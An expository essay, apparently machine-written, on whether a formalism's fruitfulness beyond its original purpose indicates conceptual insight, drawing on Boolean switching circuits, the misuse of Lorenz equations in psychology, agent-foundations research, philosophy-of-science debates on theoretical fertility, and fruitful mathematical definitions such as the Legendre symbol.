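# Fruitfulness Beyond Original Purpose as a Sign of Conceptual Insight

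## What it means for a formalism to be fruitful beyond its purpose

A formalism is a set of exact definitions, with their associated theorems and methods, devised to capture a notion or solve a problem. Probability theory and the algebra of logic are examples. Sometimes a formalism solves problems that its makers never had in mind, and many mathematicians and scientists take this as a sign that the makers had discovered something real. This inference is hard to assess because a misapplied formalism can superficially resemble a well-applied one.

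In the nineteenth century, George Boole developed an algebra of logic for calculating with true and false statements. Claude Shannon's *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (1938) showed that the same algebra describes electrical circuits of switches and relays, so engineers can use theorems of logic to find unnecessary contacts in a circuit.

Edward Lorenz published three equations in 1963 as a simplified model of convection, the churning of a heated fluid. In 2005, Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada used them to argue that people flourish when they have at least 2.9013 positive emotions for every negative one. In *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013) examined the mathematics and found no reason to think the equations apply to emotions.

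### Purpose, fruitfulness and insight

The *original purpose* of a formalism is the problem its makers' first publications say it was built to solve. The definition relies on first publications because people who have seen an idea succeed somewhere tend to remember having foreseen it.

A formalism shows *unplanned fruitfulness* when it solves problems that played no part in its design. The problems can be older than the formalism, as long as they did not influence the choice of definitions. For example, engineers applied Boole's algebra to relay circuits, and computer scientists used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, to prove theorems about algorithms. Biologists adapted Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory, to explain animal behaviour.

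*Conceptual insight* is a grasp of a real structure that many problems share, as opposed to a clever device that fits one problem. *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) illustrates the difference with an engineer who worries that a machine leaks secrets through stray radio signals, and so designs it to make those signals have zero correlation with the signals inside. But correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² have zero correlation, even though knowing x² is enough to know whether x is zero. An eavesdropper using subtler statistics can still extract information from the radio signals.

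Suppose the engineer had asked for zero *mutual information* instead. This quantity, from Shannon's later theory of communication, measures how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two signals are independent, so no statistical method can recover anything about one from the other. That is what "no leak" means, whereas zero correlation was meant to guard against the attacks the engineer had thought of.

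A formalism that solves only the problem it was made for is weak evidence of insight, because its makers could keep adjusting the definitions until they got the right answers. Competent people who keep at a problem will often find something that fits, whether or not they understand why. For example, a polynomial of degree four or less passes through any five points with different x-values. We therefore learn nothing about the process behind five measurements by fitting such a curve to them, but we learn a good deal if a sixth measurement lands on the same curve. Fitting the first problem is better evidence when a few simple requirements forced the definitions on the makers and left them little room to adjust.

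### Successes of other kinds

Popularity is probably the easiest thing to mistake for unplanned fruitfulness. The article by Fredrickson and Losada had 322 citations by April 2013, and a popular book had brought its ratio, rounded to 3, to a much wider public. The citations showed that people found the result worth repeating, not that Lorenz's equations were fruitful in psychology. Shannon saw something similar happen to information theory and warned against the fashion for it in a 1956 editorial.

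Wide use means that many people repeatedly use a formalism for the same job. After Shannon applied Boole's algebra to circuits, engineers found it useful for simplifying one circuit after another, but these repeated uses were not further evidence that Boole had understood something deep.

A planned application of a formalism is a use its makers had in mind. Shannon mentions automatic telephone exchanges and industrial motor controls, so a telephone engineer who adopted his switching algebra was using it as he intended. The same telephone exchange is a planned application of Shannon's algebra but an unplanned one of Boole's logic, so whether an application counts as planned depends on whose purpose is being considered.

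Generality is the trickiest of these. Arithmetic works for sheep, votes and stars, but this shows little about any of them, because it works for almost anything that comes in separate units. Brown and colleagues give a slightly richer example, the equation dx/dt = rx, which describes a quantity x that changes at a rate proportional to its size. It covers money at compound interest, the decay of radioactive atoms and a cooling cup of coffee (where x is the gap between the coffee's temperature and the room's). These share a structure, but a thin one. All that someone can learn about radioactive atoms from compound interest is that they decay at a rate proportional to the number remaining.

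The more conditions a subject must meet for a formalism to apply, the more we seem to learn when it does apply. Boole's algebra is fairly demanding. In Shannon's version, a contact has the value 0 when closed and 1 when open, and a plus sign means that two contacts are wired in series. So 1 + 1 = 1, because two open contacts in series block the current just as one does. Ordinary numbers break that rule, so only a rather particular kind of subject obeys it.

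### Four questions

Four questions help to tell a real case from a lookalike:

1. What did the makers, in their own words, build the formalism for?
2. What problem did it later solve?
3. Which theorem or definition did the work there?
4. Could existing tools have done it as easily?

Boole stated his purpose in the title of his 1854 book, *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought*. Shannon wanted to find the circuit with the fewest contacts that would do a given job. He showed that the postulates for switches exactly match those of the calculus of propositions, the branch of logic that deals with whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". Any theorem of that calculus is therefore also true of relay circuits once its symbols are read as describing circuits.

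Shannon's worked example makes this concrete. The circuit to be simplified has the expression

W + W′(X + Y) + (X + Z)(S + W′ + Z)(Z′ + Y + S′V)

where multiplication stands for wiring in parallel and W′ is a contact that is open when W is closed and closed when W is open. Each letter is one contact, so there are thirteen. Now, W stands alone as a term. If W is 1 the whole sum is 1 whatever the rest does, so in the rest one may as well set W to 0 and W′ to 1. The second term becomes X + Y, and the bracket (S + 1 + Z) becomes 1 and drops out. X and Y now stand alone too, so one may set them to 0 in what remains, which leaves Z(Z′ + S′V). Since Z and Z′ are never both 1, their product is always 0. The result is W + X + Y + ZS′V, a circuit of six contacts that behaves exactly like the old one.

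The case is weakest on the last question, about existing tools. Bullynck (2019), in *Switching the Engineer's Mind-Set to Boolean*, found that Shannon's paper was not an isolated result in the theory of switching. He also found that engineers could at first use the algebra in only a few situations, alongside other techniques and their own know-how. It became more widely useful only once there were standard situations to apply it to. The theorems did carry over, but their early advantage over ordinary practice was smaller than computer science lore suggests.

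With Lorenz's equations and the emotions, the trouble comes at the theorems. Lorenz's system has plenty of them, and they hold for anything that obeys the equations. To show that something does, according to Brown and colleagues, one must

- define the variables precisely, and make sure they change smoothly;
- give reasons to think they evolve without much outside influence;
- give reasons to think they evolve without much randomness;
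- give reasons to think their rate of change depends only on their present values;
- justify the particular equations, including the constants in them.

Losada's 1999 article, on which the later ones rested, met none of these conditions except arguably a small part of the first. Losada also had not taken the legitimate shortcut of defining the variables strictly, guessing the equations, and then collecting data strong enough to show that the guess was right. With that shortcut, researchers can show that a borrowed formalism fits without understanding why it does.

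### Agent foundations and deconfusion

These questions matter more than usual in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. Its researchers hope to understand how to align powerful AI, that is, how to get it to pursue beneficial goals reliably. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the program for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The topics include how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself, and how it should reason about logical claims when it cannot work out all their consequences. The researchers aim for what they call *deconfusion*, which means replacing a muddled notion with one that people can reason about. Nate Soares described it in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*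 (2018) as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Since the researchers run almost no experiments, they have to look for other signs that their definitions are good, and one such sign would be a definition that solves a problem from outside the field.

Soares uses infinity as an example of a notion that people once reasoned about badly. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to leave 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 had no good reply, but Georg Cantor's later work supplied one that a student can now learn in an afternoon. Two collections have the same size when their members can be paired off. Under that definition, adding eight members to an infinite collection leaves its size unchanged, but subtracting one infinite size from another has no single answer, so the step that led to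 8 = 0 is not allowed.

Soares and Fallenstein give a comparable example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Shannon's 1950 account of chess as a search through a tree of possible moves refuted this argument, even though no computer could build the whole tree. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do the same for general intelligence, with the ideal solution coming first and practical methods later.

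It is hard to tell partway through whether the work is succeeding. Altair (2025), in *Agent Foundations: Not Really Math, Not Really Science*, reports never having felt the need to run an experiment. Altair argues that powerful agents do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for a test, and that existing AI models do not show the phenomenon in question. A long reply to the essay objects that humans and present-day AI models are both agents of a sort, that anyone can study them, and that a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be reliable about their successors. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that no experiment could bear on the work, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that the field's open questions concern what to define, which more data may not settle.

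Direct use is not much help as a sign either. Soares wrote in the 2018 update that working AI researchers do not use MIRI's theories and are not meant to, and that for the time being progress had to be judged mostly by abstract argument, with few demonstrations. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) notes that the work touches philosophy, mathematics and computer science, but that none of these fields has embraced or fully evaluated it. Some insiders doubt the diagnosis that we are confused about agency. Wyeth (2026), in *We Are Confused About Agency*, thinks that economics, statistics, learning theory and neighbouring fields probably already contain most of the concepts needed, and that "confused" is the wrong word for what remains. Others replied that the standard picture of an agent as an expected utility maximizer has enough anomalies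 to suggest that a better one can be found.

Researchers in this position can go wrong without noticing. Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021) warns that they can come to prefer an inaccurate formalization to the informal notion it stands for. Wyeth's *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* (2026) compares much of the field's mathematics to scrying, staring hard at one thing to learn about another. Nobody has a theory of which mathematics will be informative in this way, and some problems are so absorbing that people forget what they were trying to learn. Researchers who model real neural networks at least find out when their models predict wrongly.

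Wentworth's reason to care about reuse is that a formulation that gets a concept right should turn up in many places. One way to look for such a formulation is therefore to study many instances of the concept and see whether each leads to the same mathematics. For Wentworth, though, this only finds candidates. The "acid test" is to show, by proof and by observation, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

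Soares and Fallenstein deliberately restricted their 2014 agenda to tools that would help with aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general. If one of these formalisms solves a problem in, say, economics, there is little doubt that the success was unplanned. If none does, part of the reason may be that their makers were not trying to build anything of general use, so the failure counts less against the formalisms than it would against a theory with wider ambitions.

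## Fertility as a virtue of scientific theories

Philosophers of science have long debated whether a theory deserves more credit because people have managed to extend it. They call a theory's capacity for extension and improvement its *fertility*. A formalism is a set of definitions, so unlike a theory, it makes no claims about the world until someone applies it. Most of the arguments about fertility still apply to formalisms, though some need adjusting.

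### What makes a theory fertile

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in a 1962 book that no proof can settle the choice between an established theory and its rival. Critics complained that this turned science into "mob psychology". Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), answered that scientists share at least five standards. A good theory is

- accurate, in that its consequences agree with experiments and observations;
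- consistent, both with itself and with other accepted theories;
- broad in scope, with consequences far beyond what its makers first designed it to explain;
- simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected;
- fruitful, in that it discloses new phenomena, or unnoticed relationships among known ones.

Kuhn considered fruitfulness a less standard criterion for judging theories than the others he listed, but "of special importance to actual scientific decisions". His criterion of scope is the closest to unplanned fruitfulness, because it involves comparing what a theory achieves with what it was designed to do.

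The list does not settle disputes by itself. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It clashed with the physics of the time, which needed a stationary earth to explain why stones fall. It was simpler in that it needed one circle per planet instead of two to explain the rough pattern of the motions, but calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system. Kuhn points out that Kepler's improvements in accuracy would never have happened if nobody had found other reasons to prefer the theory.

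Kuhn suggested in a footnote that scientists want fruitful theories because they want something to work on. Nolan (1999) observes in *Is Fertility Virtuous In Its Own Right?* that this puts fertility in the same class as attracting research funds or keeping out of trouble with the authorities. These are reasons to work on a theory, but not to believe it.

The philosopher Ernan McMullin thought fertility was also a reason to believe a theory. In *Values in Science*, McMullin (1983) compared a fertile theory to a good metaphor, which keeps suggesting further thoughts. Such a theory helps scientists overcome anomalies (observations that conflict with it) and extend it in new directions. In 1976 McMullin had distinguished a theory's *proven fertility*, its record of successful extensions, from its *untested fertility*, the extensions people expect of it. McMullin considered only proven fertility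 a sign of truth.

A theory can make a successful prediction without showing proven fertility. Segall's doctoral thesis, *The Fertility of Theories* (2009), gives the example of Fresnel's theory of light. Poisson calculated that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of certain shadows, and experiments soon confirmed it. This success was not proven fertility, because the prediction required no change to the theory.

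The kinetic theory of gases, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, changed in the way McMullin had in mind. In its simplest form, the theory treats molecules as points that exert forces only when they collide, and one mole of gas obeys pV = RT, where p is pressure, V volume, T temperature and R a constant. Real gases deviate from this equation. Van der Waals replaced it with (p + a/V²)(V − b) = RT, where b accounts for the space the molecules take up and a for their attraction to one another.

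By that standard, Shannon's application of Boole's algebra to relay circuits would not count towards the algebra's fertility, because he used its postulates unchanged. Unplanned fruitfulness is broader and also includes formalisms that work in a new field without being adapted.

McMullin used proven fertility to argue for scientific realism, the view that successful theories are roughly true, even about things nobody can observe. He claimed that successful theories that last have generally been fertile, and that the best explanation is that their early versions already had roughly the same structure as the real thing. Schindler (2017), in *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, calls the process of improving these early versions *de-idealisation*. He illustrates it with Newton, who first calculated orbits as if the sun could not move, then corrected this deliberate simplification by letting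 the sun and planets move around their common centre of gravity. McMullin argued that if a model did not roughly fit reality, there would be no reason for it to keep improving in this way.

McMullin was cautious about how far to take this. He was willing to say that the earth's core is made of iron and that stars are masses of glowing gas, but he was less confident about the elementary-particle theory of his day.

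### Lottery tickets and track records

Nolan denies that fertility is a separate reason to value a theory. If a fertile theory is one that raises problems and needs revising, its fertility is no reason to praise it. People must instead be valuing a theory's capacity to improve by becoming more accurate, more unified or broader in scope. Untested fertility is therefore valuable because it may lead to something else worth having. That is a good reason to spend time on a theory, provided that one can judge its prospects without first doing all the work of improving it.

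Proven fertility needs a different defence from expected fertility, because its benefits have already been received. Nolan imagines a theory, V1, that conflicts with new evidence. Scientists alter it to get V2, then drop a simplification to get V3, which makes a prediction in a new area that observers confirm. Meanwhile, somebody proposes a new theory, U1, which is exactly as accurate, simple and unified as V3. McMullin would prefer V3 because of its history. Others will say that the history is an accident, since U1 could have been the result of a long development and V3 the new proposal.

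Nolan's explanation of the preference for V3 runs as follows:

1. Many people think that evidence supports a theory more strongly if it turned up after the theory, or if nobody used it in building the theory. Nolan calls this *novel confirmation*.
2. V3 has little novel confirmation of its own, because scientists built it partly to fit the evidence that had defeated V1.
3. Behind the whole series, however, there is a general idea, that some V-like theory is right. It dates from V1, so the later successes are new evidence for it.
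4. The general idea behind U1 fits the same evidence, but all of that evidence was old when U1 appeared.
5. If novelty counts, the general idea behind V3 therefore has more support than its rival, and V3 inherits the advantage.

A general idea can survive the rejection of a specific version of it. John Dalton's atomic theory of gases was false and nobody holds it now, but the claim that gases consist of atoms or molecules gained support as later versions of the theory improved.

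Philosophers disagree about whether novelty counts in a theory's favor, and Nolan does not need to take a side. If it does, a good record of improvement is evidence for a theory, but only because novel confirmation is. If it does not, the record has no bearing on whether the theory is true. Nolan also doubts that any of this helps realism, because those who regard theories as mere instruments can agree that a record of improvement makes V3 the more dependable instrument.

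Another of Nolan's points applies directly to formalisms. A standard case of fertility is a theory that people adapt to a new field. This makes the theory broader but not likelier to be true. If anything, it makes the theory riskier, because it now contains more claims that could be wrong, and the safest "theory" would be a bare list of data. Coming from a line of broad theories does not make the latest one correct either.

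Nolan's point seems right about Boole. The algebra's success in relay circuits is no evidence that Boole had found the laws of thought. But crediting a formalism with conceptual insight means claiming that one real structure lies behind many problems. Finding a new field in which the theorems hold supports that claim, at least if the structure is not trivial. So Nolan's point rules out inferring from reuse that the original theory is true, but it still allows inferring a shared structure.

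### Can a general idea predict anything?

Nolan's argument requires that the general idea behind a series of theories contribute to their development. Segall objected in a 2008 article that it contributes very little. Segall expects the detailed history of any long-lived theory to show that each new development came from the particular state of theory and experiment at the time.

Schindler raises a similar objection. Evidence counts as a novel success for a theory only if the theory predicts it, and an idea as vague as "some atomic theory of gases is true" did not predict any of the anomalies that its versions faced. It is also unclear how general the idea may be. If "some atomic theory of gases" is allowed, then "all matter is made of atoms" or even "unobservable things exist" seems to be allowed too. Almost any later success in chemistry would then be novel evidence for these claims, which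 is absurd.

Nolan has a partial answer to the first complaint. The general idea does not predict any particular anomaly, but anyone who believes it should expect that scientists will be able to repair specific versions of it without abandoning the idea itself. This prediction can fail, but it is weak, because ingenious people can repair most theories if nobody limits the repairs.

Schindler thinks Nolan overlooked McMullin's limits on repair. McMullin credited a theory only with successful changes that were not *ad hoc*, meaning that scientists had some reason for them besides rescuing the theory. This kind of fertility cannot be a form of novel success, since scientists make the changes to fit evidence that the theory had trouble with. But it can still count in a theory's favor, because a natural repair is better than an *ad hoc* one.

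The kinetic theory of gases provides an example of a patch. It implies that the ratio of a gas's heat capacity at constant pressure to its heat capacity at constant volume is (n + 2)/n, where n is the number of independent ways a molecule can hold energy. If a molecule is treated as a point, it can move in three directions, so n = 3 and the ratio is 5/3, or about 1.67. The measured ratio for oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen was about 1.42. James Clerk Maxwell wrote in 1860 that this "overturns the whole hypothesis".

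Scientists then realised that molecules of these gases are pairs of atoms. A pair can also rotate about two axes, which makes n = 5 and the ratio 1.4, close to the measurements. But the light that gases give off suggested that the molecules vibrate too, and when Maxwell counted vibration as a sixth way to hold energy, the ratio came out at 1.33. In 1876 Ludwig Boltzmann got back to 1.4 by leaving out the vibration. Maxwell objected that this was physically implausible, and in 1900 Lord Rayleigh still insisted that two atoms remain two atoms, however tightly bound. Schindler concludes that the kinetic theory had stopped being fertile on this point, since nothing in it gave a reason for Boltzmann's change.

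Yet Boltzmann was right. According to quantum mechanics, vibrations matter only at high temperatures, so at room temperature the molecules behave as if they were rigid. The change looked like a patch because the theory was missing something nobody then knew. By contrast, physicists welcomed the extensions of the Bohr–Sommerfeld model of the atom, McMullin's favourite example, even though its electron orbits do not exist. Schindler also found that these extensions were not de-idealisations in McMullin's sense. Together, the two cases suggest that whether a change looks natural is a rather poor guide to whether it is true.

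Schindler (2018), in *Theoretical Fertility without Novel Success*, still counts the capacity for natural repair as a virtue, whatever causes it. Keas (2017), in *Systematizing the theoretical virtues*, does not choose between the accounts and defines fruitfulness as generating further discovery, which can happen through novel prediction, unification and non-ad hoc elaboration. Keas groups fruitfulness with durability and practical applicability as virtues that show only over time.

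Segall rejects Nolan's reduction but thinks McMullin's argument for realism fails for another reason. The argument requires later versions of a theory to be nearer to the truth than earlier ones, and Segall could not find a satisfactory way to measure nearness. One theory may be right about some things and a rival about others, with no neutral way to weigh them. General relativity and quantum mechanics are both highly successful but incompatible, which makes it hard to say what it means for each to be approximately true. McMullin thought that nobody could answer "how near?" and that realists did not need to. Geologists can reasonably believe that continents ride on moving plates without measuring how near that belief is to the truth. Segall replies that scientists compare theories all the time, and that a realist has to say what they are comparing if not closeness to the truth.

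Segall also notes that proven fertility depends partly on luck. A theory in an obscure area of science may never develop because too few talented people take an interest in it. Similarly, a formalism that nobody outside a small field has read will presumably have no uses outside that field, however good it is.

When a research programme's record is short or disputed, one can look at how the programme works. Evolutionary psychology, for example, explains mental traits by natural selection. David Buss, one of its leaders, points to a long list of its discoveries, whereas the biologist Stephen Jay Gould complained of its "narrow, and often barren, speculation". *What we (should) talk about when we talk about fruitfulness* (Ivani, 2018) proposes judging such a programme by the questions its researchers ask and by their heuristics, the rules of thumb they use to come up with hypotheses.

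The question "What is the function of jealousy?" allows only a function as an answer. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd would instead ask which evolutionary factors may have shaped a trait, so jealousy could turn out to be a by-product of another trait or a leftover from distant ancestors. Ivani concludes that the narrower question holds evolutionary psychology back, however many hypotheses its researchers produce. The philosopher Edouard Machery has defended the field's heuristics partly because they reduce the number of hypotheses to consider. Ivani replies that the heuristics exclude plausible hypotheses and admit unlikely ones as long as they mention a function.

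One can judge fertility this way early, before there is much of a record, and it separates fertility from mere output. But one must already know a good deal about a subject to say which questions are too narrow for it. Biologists know that evolution produces by-products, while people working on a subject whose basic concepts are in doubt have less knowledge to rely on.

### Fruitfulness without truth

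Kuhn left a problem that the philosopher Chris Haufe calls the *puzzle of promise*: how can scientists be justified in betting on a new way of doing science when the established one has already solved many problems and the new one has yet to do so? In 1962 Kuhn appealed to faith. He later proposed five criteria, but according to Haufe, the only reason Kuhn gives for trusting them is that the scientific community rewards people for meeting them. The same reasoning would justify choosing theories for being funny if scientists rewarded funny theories.

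In *Fruitfulness: Science, Metaphor, and the Puzzle of Promise* (2024), Haufe argues that a promising new idea shows scientists how to set up a whole family of problems so that they can solve them. For instance, Newton's treatment of elliptical orbits also works for orbits shaped like any other conic section, such as a parabola. Scientists then extend the set-up to new problems by analogy. Haufe defines fruitfulness as "the unexpected production of multiple families of solvable problems".

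Haufe's definition is closer to unplanned fruitfulness than Kuhn's or McMullin's because it emphasizes the unexpected. The main difference is that Haufe asks for problems that scientists can solve, and cares less about whether they have solved them. He also separates fertility from truth. He argues that a correct answer does almost nothing by itself to help with other questions, so scientists mainly value whatever makes their problems solvable. For him, whether an analogy between two problems is valid is largely a matter of agreement among the people working on them.

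Schindler and Duerr (2025), in *Chris Haufe's Fruitfulness*, find a serious gap in Haufe's account. He says little about what a scientific problem is or what makes one solvable, and he avoids the obvious answer that a solution has to fit the evidence. They also think he underrates past success, since Newton's *Principia* and Darwin's *Origin* already contained impressive results, which gave scientists good reason to expect more. They point out that in 1977 Larry Laudan had already distinguished reasons for accepting a theory from reasons for pursuing it, and that there is now a whole literature on which ideas are worth pursuing.

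Kuehn, in *Chris Haufe. Fruitfulness* (2026), separates a strong version of Haufe's thesis, that truth is not an ideal that governs scientific inquiry, from a modest one, that scientific achievement lies somewhere between the solved problem and the unsolved one. Kuehn prefers the modest version, on which scientists choose theories to maximise the solutions they will eventually reach, even if that means fewer solutions now. This view answers much of the puzzle of promise without giving up on truth. Kuehn still asks whether a solution counts, for Haufe, because it adds to knowledge of the world or because it keeps the research programme running.

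Losada's use of the Lorenz equations to model emotions shows why it matters whether agreement among practitioners is enough to make an analogy valid. The equations gave psychologists new problems that looked solvable, since anyone could count the positive and negative emotions in a group and work out the ratio. If agreement is enough, it is hard to see what was wrong with the analogy before critics objected to it. Their objection, that nothing tied the equations to emotions, makes sense only if fruitfulness requires some fit with the world.

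## Fruitful definitions in logic and mathematics

A definition only fixes how people will use a word, so it cannot turn out to be false the way a theory can. If a mathematician defines a "blip" as a number that is either 4 or a multiple of 19, nobody can object that the definition is false. McMullin's argument that fertile theories are probably close to the truth therefore does not apply directly to definitions. Yet mathematicians talk about finding the "right" definition and treat it as a discovery. Tappenden, in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, quotes the mathematician Joe Harris, who thinks the progress of algebraic geometry appears as much in its definitions as in its theorems. This raises the question of what mathematicians discover when they find the right definition.

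### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave one answer in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He was interested in *explication*, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that can do its work. Zoologists, for example, replaced the everyday concept of a fish with one that Carnap called *piscis*, which covers, roughly, cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and so leaves out whales. Carnap judged a replacement by four criteria:

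- *Similarity*: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though Carnap allowed considerable differences.
- *Exactness*: explicit rules govern its use.
- *Fruitfulness*: it is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements", meaning empirical laws or, for a logical concept, theorems.
- *Simplicity*: the concept and its laws are simple. This matters mainly for choosing between concepts that do well on the other criteria.

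Temperature is another of Carnap's examples. It replaced "warm" and "cold" for scientific purposes, and it appears in laws such as pV = RT, which nobody could state in the old terms.

All four criteria are matters of degree. Brun (2015) points out in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that an inexact concept has no single correct replacement, and that several may be adequate. An explication is therefore better or worse for a theory's purposes, rather than true or false.

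Counting laws or theorems is a crude way to measure fruitfulness, however. Any theorem has infinitely many consequences, and most are worthless, such as "A and A" when the theorem is A. Tappenden suggests that a definition needs *significant* consequences, and that a consequence can be significant because it helps to explain why something is so.

Koch, in *Carnapian Explications, Experimental Philosophy, and Fruitful Concepts*, also finds Carnap's test too narrow, since philosophers studying justice or knowledge are often not looking for laws or theorems. The philosopher Mark Pinder proposed that a concept is more fruitful, other things being equal, if the relevant researchers adopt it. Koch replies that this confuses theoretical with practical success, and would accept adoption only as an indicator of fruitfulness. That seems right, and the indicator can mislead, as the many citations of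 Fredrickson and Losada's ratio show.

### Frege on worthless definitions

Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, had proposed a different test in *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (1884), where he tried to make it plausible that arithmetic is a branch of logic. In section 70 he wrote that definitions show their value by being fruitful. He dismissed as worthless any definition that "could just as well be omitted and leave no link missing" in a chain of proofs.

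Frege applied the test to his own definition of number. A waiter who puts one knife to the right of every plate knows that there are as many knives as plates without counting either. Frege used this kind of pairing, as Cantor did for infinite collections, to say when two concepts have the same number of instances. He then defined the number belonging to a concept as, in effect, the collection of all concepts whose instances pair off with its own. He admitted that this definition would hardly look correct at first, and set out to show that the familiar properties of numbers follow from it. Wentworth's "acid test" for definitions in agent foundations is much the same test.

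Frege also thought that definitions tend to be fruitful when they draw new boundaries. If concepts are like regions on a sheet of paper, a definition that just lists traits, such as "yellow and metallic", marks out a region using existing lines. The definition of a continuous function draws new lines, and nobody can tell in advance everything that will follow from it.

Every definition seems to fail Frege's test. Boddy, in *Frege's unification*, explains that Frege required definitions to be *eliminable*, so that one can always replace the defined word with its defining phrase, and *non-creative*, so that they never make anything provable that was unprovable before. For example, any proof about primes can be rewritten without the word "prime", though the proof gets longer. Frege said in 1879 that nothing follows from a definition that one could not infer without it, and in 1914 he called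 definitions "wholly inessential and dispensable" from a logical point of view.

Schirn, in *Frege on the Purpose and Fruitfulness of Definitions*, concludes that Frege gave up his 1884 view. Boddy (2021), in *Frege on the Fruitfulness of Definitions*, thinks Frege's earlier and later views only appear to conflict, because a definition can both explain a concept that people already use and introduce an abbreviation into a system of proofs. On this reading, a fruitful definition does both by being used in proofs about the concept it explains. Those proofs show that the explanation supplied everything needed to derive the known laws.

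Even in 1914 Frege allowed that scientists may discover that a notion they had long treated as simple has parts, and that a statement they had taken as an axiom may then become a theorem. The analysis, which the definition merely records, makes the new proof possible. This is a reasonable account of how someone can discover a definition, and it does not require the definition itself to be true.

Frege's case also shows that a proof is only as good as the system it belongs to. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Frege's formal system, which meant that anything could be proved in it. Frege's proofs of the laws of arithmetic therefore established nothing by themselves. But logicians later found that the laws follow from the pairing principle alone, without the axiom that caused the contradiction, so the idea of pairing the waiter's knives with plates was sound.

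### The Legendre symbol

Tappenden's main example is a definition that at first looks like a trick. A number n is a *square modulo p* if the square of some whole number leaves the same remainder as n when divided by p. For instance, 2 is a square modulo 7 because 3² = 9, and both 9 and 2 leave remainder 2. The squares modulo 7 are the multiples of 7 and the numbers that leave remainder 1, 2 or 4.

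The law of quadratic reciprocity relates two questions about different odd primes p and q, whether p is a square modulo q and whether q is a square modulo p. The answers are the same unless both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, in which case they are opposite. There is no obvious reason why the two questions should be related. Leonhard Euler conjectured the law from examples, and Carl Friedrich Gauss proved it decades later.

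The *Legendre symbol*, named after the mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre, makes it possible to state the law without separate cases. For an odd prime p, the symbol (n/p), which here does not mean division, is

- 1 if n is a square modulo p and not a multiple of p;
- −1 if n is not a square modulo p;
- 0 if n is a multiple of p.

The law is then

(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4).

For 3 and 7, the exponent is 2 × 6 / 4 = 3, so the product should be −1. This is correct, because 3 is not a square modulo 7, so (3/7) = −1, while 7 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and 1 is a square, so (7/3) = 1. For 5 and 11, the exponent is 4 × 10 / 4 = 10, so the product should be +1. Since 4² = 16 leaves remainder 5 on division by 11, (5/11) = 1, and since 11 leaves remainder 1 on division by 5, (11/5) = 1.

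A sceptic can say that the formula is tidy only because Legendre's definition hides the separate cases. One could "unify" milkshakes and Saturn in the same way, by inventing a word for anything that is either. The symbol does shorten proofs. Gauss's first proof of the law went through eight cases, and in 1858 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a slightly more general version of the symbol to reduce them to two. But this could just mean that the notation is convenient.

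Tappenden argues that whether the symbol is natural is itself a mathematical question, and that mathematicians have answered it. Part of the evidence is fairly elementary. The symbol is *multiplicative*, meaning that (mn/p) = (m/p)(n/p). For example, neither 3 nor 5 is a square modulo 7, so their product, 15, should be a square, because (−1)(−1) = 1. It is, because 15 leaves remainder 1, which is 1². The symbol's value also depends only on the remainder when n is divided by p.

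These properties make the symbol useful for calculation. One could find out whether 35 is a square modulo 101 by squaring the numbers from 1 to 50 and checking the remainders, or one could use (35/101) = (5/101)(7/101). Since 101 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, reciprocity lets us swap the numbers in each symbol without changing its value. This gives (5/101) = (101/5) = (1/5) = 1 and (7/101) = (101/7) = (3/7) = −1. The product is −1, so 35 is not a square modulo 101.

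The stronger evidence came from attempts to generalise the law. Gauss found several proofs of quadratic reciprocity because he wanted one that would extend to higher powers. To deal with fourth powers, he had to enlarge the whole numbers to include numbers like 2 + 3i, where i is the square root of −1. *History of mathematics illuminates philosophy of mathematics* (2024) treats the judgment that an approach is fruitful as a prediction, usually a tacit one, that it will lead to further discoveries. Gauss's hopes for reciprocity were such a prediction. In 1900 David Hilbert included finding the most general reciprocity law in his list of central problems, and mathematicians regard the law that Emil Artin proved in 1927 as a landmark solution.

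Artin's law uses a function called the *Artin symbol*, and a small case shows how it is related to Legendre's symbol. The numbers a + b√5, where a and b are fractions, have exactly two symmetries, or rearrangements that preserve arithmetic. One leaves every number where it is, and the other swaps √5 with −√5. The Artin symbol assigns to each prime p other than 5 the symmetry that has the same effect as raising to the pth power when multiples of p are ignored.

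- For p = 11, raising √5 to the 11th power gives 5⁵√5 = 3125√5. Since 3125 is one more than a multiple of 11, this amounts to √5, so the symmetry leaves everything in place.
- For p = 7, raising √5 to the 7th power gives 5³√5 = 125√5. Since 125 is one less than a multiple of 7, this amounts to −√5, so the symmetry is the swap.

If we write 1 for leaving everything in place and −1 for the swap, these are the Legendre symbols (5/11) and (5/7). The division into squares and non-squares, which looked artificial, corresponds to a choice between two symmetries.

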